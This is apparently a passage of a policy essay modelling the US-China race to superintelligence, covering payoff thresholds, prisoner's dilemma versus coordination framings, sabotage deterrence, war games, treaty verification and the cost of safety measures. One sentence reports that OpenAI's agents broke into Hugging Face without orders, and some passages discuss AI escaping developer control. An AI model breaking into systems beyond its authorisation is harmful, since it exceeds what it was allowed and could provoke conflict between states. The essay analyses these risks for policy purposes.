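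A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. C can be as large as we like, so a catastrophe may be far worse than losing. A state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−lead ÷ σ)]

If both states make the same choice, the lead is the capability gap between them, Δ. A state that races while the other pauses adds 0.15 to its lead. The remaining parameter, σ, has the opposite effect to decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so when σ is low, a state with a small lead usually wins. At a σ of 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable state that pauses wins 82% of the time.

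If B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, a state prefers to pause while its rival pauses when

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (its chance of losing if both choose alike) − 1

and prefers to pause while its rival races when

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (its chance of losing if both choose alike) − 1

For two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a mutual pause is stable once C is at least about 1.6. A state pauses against a racing rival only once C reaches about 8.9. Unlike in the RAND model, the size of the catastrophe still matters when the rival is racing. The pausing state wins 18% of the time, and no catastrophe occurs when it does. If C is large enough, that chance is worth more than an even chance of winning a race that risks catastrophe.

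These thresholds are easier to compare with other estimates in terms of the loss ratio, d. Relative to a safe win, a state loses W if its rival wins safely and 1 + C if there is a catastrophe, so

d = W ÷ (1 + C)

Roussel and colleagues do not make this conversion. It turns their two thresholds for equal states into loss ratios of about 0.39 and 0.10. A state pauses when its d is below the figure in the table:

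| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Frontrunner pauses if laggard pauses | Frontrunner pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if frontrunner pauses | Laggard pauses if frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Δ = 0) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | Any d up to 1 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

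Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. Between equally matched states, the outcome depends on d. When d is below 0.10, both states pause (Safe Harmony). Between 0.10 and 0.39, each pauses if it expects the other to (Trust). Above 0.39, both race (Preemption). The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires a large gap between the states. For example, if the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning and both states have a d of 0.3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to take advantage of the pause.

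A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The 80% row matches the running example, in which China has a 20% chance of being first. If both countries have a d of 0.3, the United States would pause if China did, but China would race anyway, so the United States would race too. If China's d were 0.2 instead, a mutual pause would be stable. How much China fears American dominance can therefore decide the outcome, even when the United States is far ahead.

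Doubling σ to 0.2 raises the thresholds for equal states from 0.39 and 0.10 to about 0.57 and 0.32, because racing then brings less of an advantage. The parameter σ measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins.

A mutual pause in the model differs from a moratorium because one of the states still ends up with perfectly safe superintelligence. A frontrunner with a 73% chance of winning keeps that chance during the pause, whereas under a real ban it would have to give up superintelligence. The 15% risk also favors pausing, because it comes from surveys about AI as a whole and the model attributes all of it to racing.

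Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly perceive C as high, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, polls of Americans, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. China signed the declaration, so the evidence is not only Western. But a state can worry about catastrophe and still perceive C as below 1.6, and some of the policies did not last. President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI safety, which they also cite, in January 2025.

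### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a working paper from December 2025 that he revised in May 2026, considers the end of a race. Two players are both able to deploy AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. Their expected payoffs are

going first: (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

going second: S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

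V is the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, and S the second player's share of the value. Deploying also lowers the first player's payoff by I. If the AGI is unsafe, both players lose D.

The term (1 − π) · D is the same in both lines. When a player compares going first with going second, it cancels, and going first is better whenever

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S) · π]

This condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. Waiting gives a player no protection, because the other player's AGI would be just as likely to ruin them both.

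A player that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would require a much higher value:

V > [I + (1 − π) · D] ÷ [(1 − S) · π]

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Suppose π is 0.8, D is 500, I is 10 and S is 0. Players race to deploy once V passes 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only above 137.5. At a V of 100, going first has an expected payoff of −30 and going second −100. Each player therefore tries to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D doubles to 1,000, the payoffs drop to −130 and −200, but going first is still better by 70. The suicide region now extends to a V of 262.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring either player.

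Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive. The state's payoff from waiting is about zero, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry. If π is 0.8 for a player's own AGI and 0.7 for its rival's, going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 50 when D is 500 and 100 when D is 1,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Because the premium grows with D, the race speeds up when the potential catastrophe is worse, and the Americans who most fear reckless Chinese developers have the strongest reason to beat them.

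Tan therefore argues that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, since it would mainly raise the players' estimates of D. But a disaster might also convince players that AGI is less likely to be safe, which would lower π and, under his formula, raise the threshold for racing. In the example, though, halving π to 0.4 would raise the threshold only from 12.5 to 25.

### Liability and prize-sharing

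Tan proposes two ways to shrink the suicide region. One is liability that falls only on the player who deploys, so the penalty does not cancel. Before deploying, that player would have to deposit money with an independent custodian, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to come before any catastrophe because there might be nobody left to collect it afterwards.

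A deposit of 2D would raise the threshold for racing to the level that is best for the two players jointly, because each of them loses D in a catastrophe. In the example, the deposit is 1,000 and the threshold is 262.5. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the loss from global ruin, but even a deposit of 100 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. Requiring deposits could be a useful rule for companies within one country, but no authority exists that could hold or confiscate deposits from the United States and China.

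The other remedy is to guarantee the second player part of the prize, so that it has less to fear from waiting. A treaty could do this with a windfall clause, which redistributes very large profits from AI. In the example, the second player's share would have to be about 48% to eliminate the suicide region. A share of 30% raises the threshold only to about 31, and a share of 40% to 62.5.

In a national cost-benefit analysis, sharing the prize lowers d, because citizens who will receive much of the benefit lose less when the rival wins. Money is the easy part of the prize to share, but Americans who fear Chinese coercion would also want some guarantee about how China would use its military advantage, and a payment would not provide one.

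### Which assumptions fit the facts

Much of the disagreement about a racing rival comes from whose behavior determines the danger in each model. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the loss c if either accelerates, even if the careful country wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions count. If we change the RAND example so that countries suffer c only if the winner accelerated, the threshold for restraint becomes about 17 if the rival holds back and 40 if it races. The size of the catastrophe now matters even when the rival races, because a careful country prevents the catastrophe whenever it wins.

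Evidence about developers fits the assumption of Roussel and colleagues better. Some companies take many more precautions than others, and in the running example almost three-quarters of the risk to Americans comes from American systems. More care at home should therefore protect Americans even if China races. It would not remove all of the risk, whereas a pause does in the model.

Neither model includes danger from the country that finishes second, although its systems might also escape control. Abraham and colleagues suggest as an extension that the risk could be higher when both countries accelerate than when only one does. Suppose c is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. If its rival is racing, a country that accelerates gains 12 but raises c by 20, so it should hold back even though its rival does not.

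Tan attributes his difference from the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet started racing, whereas he assumes that the opponent accelerates. His result matches the right-hand column of the RAND table, where the rival is certain to accelerate and c cancels in the same way.

American and Chinese companies are already competing hard, so Tan is right that the players are choosing in the middle of a race. But his result also requires that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys something just as dangerous. An American company with a seven-month lead can usually spend another month on safety and still deploy first, with a safer system. China might also slow down if the United States did, since Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

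Tan makes an exception for such cases. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the pressure and weigh the full harm of a catastrophe. He expects the danger to return near the end of the race, when a lagging player that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. His model therefore describes a possible close finish better than it describes the present.

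The models also differ in what the loser receives. Tan puts the loser's share close to zero because he expects AGI to let the winner dominate every field. In the RAND model the loser gets some benefit from using the technology, and Roussel and colleagues try a W of 0.7 as well as 1. With the lower W, equal states will pause together at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Given the doubts about whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence, a share near zero is better treated as the worst case than as the starting point. Unless there is a catastrophe, though, Tan's formula never makes the loser worse off than if nobody had built AGI. The prospect of a winner using AGI for coercion would increase the pressure to go first.

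### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. A comment on the blog post *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point* suggests that some of them may only mean that the right choice depends on what others do. That is nearly the opposite of a prisoner's dilemma, in which the right choice for each player is the same whatever the others do.

Whether the race is modeled as a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game affects policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would break an agreement to pause even if it were sure the other would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties. In a coordination game, each state would keep the agreement if it trusted the other to keep it, and the main task is to give both states that assurance.

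Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, another name for this kind of coordination game. The United States might race if it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They claim that the same beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A state that puts survival first should then prefer cooperation. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI development is clearly an arms race, since going fast may not be good even for a selfish country.

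*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, presents the argument in a simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. The winner of a safe race gains as much as the loser loses. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe. A state whose rival isn't building should hold back too if the chance of catastrophe is above

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

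If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe has to be above 50% to deter a state from racing. The threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post makes this argument in reply to Hunter Ash, who had written on social media that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

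In the post's model, the severity of losing doesn't affect whether a mutual pause is stable, because a state cannot lose to a rival that isn't building. In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, so fear of coming second matters even when both countries hold back. The post's assumption fits a complete ban, while RAND's fits a slowdown in which development continues.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, objects instead that any treaty would be unstable, because states could break out of it too easily and a state that fell months behind might never recover. States might therefore be unable to trust each other even in a coordination game. Ash likewise notes that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a dangerous AI may be the same act as using it. A country that discovered a secret project too late would have no way to retaliate.

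*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root finds that repeating the game makes competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find conditions in which repetition helps. But when Root adds existential and other risks that build up over time, cooperation becomes possible.

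Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the numbers, so two officials who look at the same race can reasonably disagree. We can write the RAND condition in terms of d by treating c as the extra risk of catastrophe from accelerating, multiplied by the citizens' loss from a catastrophe. Accelerating is then the better choice against a restrained rival when

d > extra risk ÷ (0.5 − x)

The table keeps x at 0.3 and uses the two people from the earlier example who disagree about Chinese dominance, the sceptic (d = 0.06) and the believer (d = 0.32). The last two columns show how confident each must be that China will hold back for American restraint to be the better choice.

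| Extra risk from accelerating | Prisoner's dilemma if d is above | Confidence the sceptic needs | Confidence the believer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 0.10 | 60% | No confidence is enough |
| 5 points | 0.25 | 24% | No confidence is enough |
| 10 points | 0.50 | 12% | 64% |
| 15 points | 0.75 | 8% | 43% |

The sceptic is in a coordination game in every row, while the believer is in a prisoner's dilemma until the extra risk passes 6.4 points. Better evidence about how much danger racing adds could therefore change the believer's mind about an agreement, even if they still feared China as much. Chinese officials would also have to find restraint worthwhile by their own estimates, and an American official who finds it worthwhile still has to judge whether they would.

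## How the rival responds: sabotage, war and agreement

A government that expects to lose a race for overwhelming power can attack the leader's project, or offer to stop if the leader stops too. Both responses change what Americans gain by racing, but the cost-benefit test for a safety measure leaves them out. In that test, an American delay raises China's chance of being first by Δq, and Chinese leaders otherwise wait to see who wins.

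### The costs of winning

Supporters of a crash programme to build superintelligence often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They believe the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that this belief also makes war, loss of control over the AI and the end of democracy at home more likely.

A rival that understood what superintelligence could do would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but a project that large is very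 hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't help, because a rival that cannot copy the American project has more reason to attack it.

Loss of control would be worst with a system that could defeat every army, and Katzke and Futerman think it would also be more likely. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, since rivals could keep up with slow progress or intervene in time. Methods that control today's system might then fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have little time to invent replacements. If developers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

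James Fearon doubts that AI will bring a decisive advantage, but in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues he reaches a similar conclusion about people who expect one. He argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to get it first would make little sense, because citizens could not safely trust even their own government with it.

We can add these dangers to the running example with invented numbers. Suppose a crash programme cuts China's chance of being first from 20% to 10%, but haste raises the risk from American systems from 10% to 12%. The programme also adds five percentage points to the chance of a war that kills 30% of Americans. An American victory without a catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in dictatorship at home, which counts as 0.6, the same as conquest did earlier.

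| What the calculation includes | Expected loss if d is 0.3 | Expected loss if d is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No crash programme | 0.161 | 0.280 |
| Crash programme, with only its effect on China's chances | 0.131 | 0.190 |
| Adding the extra risk from American systems | 0.149 | 0.208 |
| Adding the war | 0.164 | 0.223 |
| Adding dictatorship at home | 0.187 | 0.247 |

At a loss ratio of 0.3, the programme looks worthwhile only if we leave out the added risk of war. At a loss ratio of 1, it remains worthwhile with that risk included, and the added chance of war would have to reach about 16 percentage points to reverse the result. Katzke and Futerman could reply that someone who uses a loss ratio of 1 can't justify the modest war risk assumed here, because anyone who expects Chinese superintelligence to conquer America should expect Beijing to be just as afraid of an American one.

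Their example also depends on d. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Because they treat Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, the United States builds. If dominance were 0.3 times as bad as losing control (d = 0.3) and Chinese systems carried a 15% risk of catastrophe, holding back would have an expected loss of 0.081, against 0.10 for building. At that level of risk, building is the better choice only if d is above about 0.41.

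The argument needs a different basis if the advantage is large but not overwhelming. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would let other countries keep up. A rival would then have little reason to risk war, and a coup at home would be harder, but winning the race would also be worth less. By the earlier estimates, a temporary military edge has a d of at most 0.05. At that value, with no war and no dictatorship, the crash programme still raises the expected loss from 0.119 to 0.127, because hastily built systems remain dangerous regardless of the military balance. If haste added one point of risk instead of two, the programme would roughly break even.

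### Why a country might attack first

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational governments should usually prefer a deal that gives each about what it could expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives one reason they may fail to reach one. A state that is about to become stronger has a commitment problem, meaning it cannot bind itself to keep today's promises once it has the power to break them.

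Suppose China and the United States are equally strong and would divide whatever they are disputing in half. A war would cost each side the equivalent of 30% of it, so China can expect 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2, from fighting now. If American superintelligence would cut China's share to 0.05, China does better by fighting. Both countries would prefer a deal in which China permanently kept 0.4, but the United States would have no reason to honour it later. In this simple version, which leaves out any concessions the United States could make beforehand, China attacks if

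present share − cost of attacking > share after the American advance

A large but not overwhelming advantage might leave China with 0.35. War would not be worthwhile, but sabotage might be. If China could preserve the present balance with a cyberattack and lose 0.05 in doing so, it would expect 0.45, which is better than either 0.35 or 0.05. A smaller American advantage therefore makes war less likely but still gives China a motive for sabotage.

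Fearon's recent chapter gives a reason to doubt that China's share would ever fall to 0.05. He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not made it give up its nuclear weapons. A weaker China could likewise protect its vital interests, though it might lose disputes over things it valued less.

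But Chinese leaders would act on their own beliefs, and they might not accept Fearon's argument. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win the same war. Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter for the collection, warns that fear of a disarming AI attack could provoke a war even if such an attack were impossible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

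Sarah Kreps makes the unusual argument that, given this uncertainty, a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which states have to guess what their rivals can do. Her argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed, though, and a government that fears losing has good reasons to hide its progress.

### What players do in war games

Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, but Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues simulated one in a tabletop game. They ran it 43 times between 2020 and 2024, with players in charge of governments and AI developers. In a summary of the results, Katzke and Futerman report that states that fell behind regularly went to war. Without a treaty to protect their independence, those states could see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence. International agreements also came up repeatedly, as did doubts about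 whether they would hold.

These findings rest on the impressions of the people who ran the sessions, and the players risked nothing by starting a war. They support the claim that the losing side would naturally think of attacking, but they can't show how likely a real attack would be.

RAND has held a larger series of exercises about AI crises. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions, each based on one of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players respond to an emergency that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI, in a discussion led by someone acting as the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four sessions in which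 players formed a mock National Security Council committee and recommended an American response.

A format like this can show what American officials would argue about and what information they would lack, but it is poor evidence about Beijing because everyone on the committee plays an American.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a losing country has reason to attack, each country might avoid bidding for dominance because it expects the other to wreck the attempt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), summarise MAIM as the idea that rivals would respond to any aggressive bid for dominance with preventive sabotage.

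Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks. States can already threaten each other's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, and the three want to make this threat a stable form of deterrence. They contrast their approach with earlier proposals for one state to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

For MAIM to work, each country must be able to detect a dangerous project in time, disrupt it and avoid a wider war afterwards. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. A simple condition shows why it might not be. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

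chance that the project brings dominance × chance that sabotage prevents it × loss from dominance > chance that sabotage starts a war × loss from the war

Suppose sabotage works half the time, dominance is 0.6 as bad as catastrophe and a war is 0.3 as bad. If the project has a 20% chance of bringing dominance, sabotage is worth the risk to a government as long as the chance of starting a war is below 20%. If the project has only a 5% chance of bringing dominance, the limit falls to 5%. The threat of sabotage is therefore hard to believe early in a project, when nobody can tell whether it will bring dominance, and by the time the danger is obvious it may be too late to act.

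*Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotage would slow AI rather than stop it, could escalate, and would deter less if developers learned to protect their projects. This last point puts MAIM in conflict with other security policies, because MAIM cannot deter a project that nobody can sabotage. Mueller suggests that countries can discourage preventive attacks by hardening or hiding their AI facilities, and American companies need better security against theft anyway.

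Governments may also struggle to tell sabotage from an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without any order from Washington. If similar agents broke into DeepSeek during a crisis, Beijing might well assume that the American government had sent them.

A defender of MAIM could reply that nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades despite doubts about whether any leader would really retaliate. Covert sabotage takes less nerve than nuclear war, and even a moderate chance of it might deter a government from an expensive project. That is a fair answer on credibility, but the analogy is weaker in another respect. Under MAIM, a country has to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival is building, whereas a nuclear power has to carry out its threat only after the other side attacks.

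Mazarr would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, along with defences against AI-enabled weapons, and do not try to win the race or slow it. A power grid that could survive Chinese cyberattacks would lower d, so a Chinese lead would harm Americans less, however likely it was.

### When shared risks accumulate

Root's games begin with mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, both of which make the rivalry worse. The games leave room for cooperation only once shared risks build up. These risks include misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and systems with goals their developers did not intend, and they may give countries reason to cooperate against proliferation.

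A made-up game illustrates how this could happen. Two countries get 10 points each if neither sabotages the other and 4 each if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. A country therefore gains 2 points by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Now suppose that each act of sabotage also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose 100 points. This lowers the saboteur's expected score by 1, so it still gains 1 from sabotage. But if the added risk recurs in each of five rounds, the expected loss is about 5, and restraint is better whatever the other country does.

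The catastrophe matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because each country's own conduct adds to the danger.

### What an agreement has to verify

Countries that prefer mutual restraint still need some assurance that the other side will hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so inspection could be far from perfect. The threshold is this low because they value winning alone at only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, a country would race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

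*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines the goal of verification as checking that large-scale AI development and deployment follow agreed rules on models, data and code. Testing public products is not enough, because a country could use systems the public never sees for cyberattacks or unsafe research. A model's behaviour also doesn't reveal its full training history. The paper proposes more than 20 methods, including sensors that track how much work AI chips do. It groups them into six layers, each with a method for every part of the verification task.

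Inspectors also have to find violations early enough for the other country to respond. If they have a 20% chance of discovering a secret project each month, the project has a 21% chance of staying hidden for seven months, roughly the length of the American lead. If the monthly chance of discovery is 40%, the chance of staying hidden that long falls to 3%. As in the repeated version of RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, a country gains less from cheating when the other side notices quickly.

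*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing power for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to inspect for it directly. But post-training now uses a large share of leading companies' computing power, so a limit on pre-training alone would leave out much of what makes new models more capable.

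Inspection can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance may reveal such secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider AI an especially difficult case for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often look identical. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

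Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to control than AI in general because it would need unusually large data centres, which countries could keep separate from military computers, and because no economy yet depends on it. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could train it across many sites or with far less computing power. Even now their view seems optimistic, because companies use their largest data centres for commercial models and might reach superintelligence by improving those models step by step.

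A verified agreement reduces the loss from delay because China slows down too. The table applies the earlier bell curve and sharp finish line to a seven-month American pause.

| Share of the American delay that also delays China | Rise in China's chance of being first (Δq) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 |

An agreement could also lower q if it ruled out a secret dash by China. If that narrowed the bell curve's standard deviation from 8.3 to 5 months, China's chance of being first would drop from 20% to 8% with no change in the expected lead. Better information alone would not lower q, since inspectors might just as easily find that China was closer than Americans thought.

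The pressure to cut safety falls if inspectors check precautions as well as capabilities. In the Armstrong model, teams take risks because a rival could overtake them by taking more. A minimum safety standard that both sides can verify removes that reason. Revealing capabilities without restraining anyone could increase the risk, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities does so when a race is decisive.

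Researchers have done less work on how to respond when inspectors find a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists proportionate responses among the questions for future research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a moratorium, has argued that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of such a conflict would be enough to deter violations. Relying on that fear is close to MAIM, but an agreement would at least define which projects justify sabotage, which would make the threat more credible and less likely to be carried out by mistake.

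All of this assumes that leaders want an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls and strong security. Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests the opposite, because China has the strongest motive to attack when it can neither catch up with the United States nor copy its AI.

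A narrower deal would need less trust. In an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States could work with China to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents without sharing its models or slowing down. The talks that the two governments agreed to hold in 2026 could start with such a deal. It would leave Δq unchanged but make either side less likely to mistake an escaped AI agent for an act of war.

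## Which safety spending the rival argument lowers and which it raises

A government that fears Chinese dominance should treat a hotline for AI incidents very differently from a six-month pause, even though both are safety measures. The hotline does not slow the United States down, while the pause could eliminate most of its lead.

### Sorting measures by their effect on the lead

The table applies the expected-loss formula to four invented measures. It starts from the running example, with a 20% chance that China is first (q), a 10% risk from American systems (r_o) and a 15% risk from Chinese ones (r_r). The gain is the fall in Americans' expected loss, before subtracting the measure's monetary cost. A loss ratio (d) of 0 represents someone who does not fear Chinese dominance.

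| What the measure does | Effect in the example | Gain if d is 0 | Gain if d is 0.3 | Gain if d is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs time | r_o falls by 2 points, q rises by 3 | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.012 |
| Costs only money | r_o falls by 2 points | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Protects the lead | q falls by 3 points | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Lowers the rival's own risk | r_r falls by 2 points | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0 |

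Pauses, long pre-release tests and limits on computing power can all cause delays. These measures become harder to justify as d rises, and the one in the example is no longer justified once d passes about 0.55.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and public evaluators that test models for dangerous abilities both cost mostly money. Fear of Chinese rule doesn't change their value, though if China's chance of being first were 40%, the gain would drop, but only from 0.016 to 0.012. They do shorten the lead a little, because a chip that runs a safety experiment can't train the next model. At 3.25 months of lead per doubling of computing power, a company that moved a tenth of its chips to safety work would lose about two weeks.

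Keeping spies away from model weights protects the lead. This is worth more than the alignment research to someone with a d of 1, but very little to someone with no fear of Chinese dominance, and then only because Chinese systems carry slightly more risk. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that better security would probably achieve little at present, since companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars and Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them. That is a reason to expect less than three points from the measure today, though this may soon change because more powerful models are more attractive to steal.

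The blog also describes much of AI safety as ordinary engineering, such as making a model do what its user asks and stopping it from inventing facts. Businesses and armies are likely to adopt a reliable system sooner, so this work can lower both r_o and q.

Stronger defences for power grids and hospitals reduce d itself. If they lowered it from 0.3 to 0.25, the gain would be about 0.009, the same as from the measure that protects the lead. Yet the Trump administration's 2027 budget request would cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyberdefence agency, by about $707 million, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). An official who fears Chinese hackers has a strong reason to oppose that cut.

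Shared safety methods, incident channels and verified agreements can lower the risk from Chinese systems. They become more valuable as China's chance of being first rises and as its systems become more dangerous. A method that removes a tenth of the Chinese risk is worth 0.002 in the running example, but 0.011 if q and r_r are both 0.40. These measures are worth less the worse one expects Chinese rule to be. People worried about China may therefore disagree about sharing safety research, depending on whether they fear reckless Chinese development or Chinese rule.

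Sharing can also help Chinese companies build better products. If d is 0.3 and we count only the effect on Chinese systems, the shared method in the table does more harm than good once it raises China's chance of being first by about one percentage point. An incident channel is less risky in this respect because it passes on warnings rather than techniques.

### Why time is scarcer than money

The value of a statistical life gives a rough price for a month of lead. If the race has a sharp finish line, giving up the first month raises China's chance of being first by about 3.5 percentage points. With d at 0.3, and ignoring any difference in accident risk, the expected loss is 0.0105, or $36 trillion for 340 million Americans. In a gradual contest, giving up that month raises the chance of Chinese dominance by only 0.4 percentage points. With d at 0.6, the expected loss is about $8 trillion.

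Multiplication overstates sums this large, but even if the true figures are a tenth as big, a single day of lead is worth between about $27 billion and $120 billion. Shulman and Thornley's proposed package would spend at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade.

Safety research would probably run out of trained people and good ideas long before it had spent the sums that cost-benefit analysis can justify. UK AISI, Britain's testing institute, has one of the larger public budgets for this work, at roughly $80 million a year. The $100 billion that Jones calls straightforward to justify would pay for about 1,250 institutes of that size. Even if the benefit were cut by a fifth to allow for the chance that China is first, the justified spending would probably still be far more than the field could use.

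A government should therefore be willing to spend a lot of money to make a safety measure faster. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before its release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the company generally could not release the model until it had acted on the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. An agency with too few testers would either use the full 60 days or let the model through unexamined. Paying for enough staff and computers to finish in a week would avoid both outcomes.

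If a 30-day review shortened the American lead by a full month, it would have to cut the risk from American systems by about 1.3 percentage points to pass the cost-benefit test, assuming a d of 0.3 and a sharp finish line. In a gradual contest, 0.3 points would be enough. The lead may shrink by much less than a month, because the company can keep developing its next model during the review. ChinaTalk expects holding back finished models to preserve the true American lead, or even widen it.

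### Alexander's case that safety rules cost almost nothing

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten gives the best-known estimate of what safety rules would cost the United States in the race. It considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. Under these, the largest AI companies would have to:

- publish the rules that their models follow, along with a safety policy
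- leave whistleblowers unpunished
- test whether their models can help to cause mass casualties, for example by hacking critical infrastructure or designing biological weapons
- tell the government about dangerous results.

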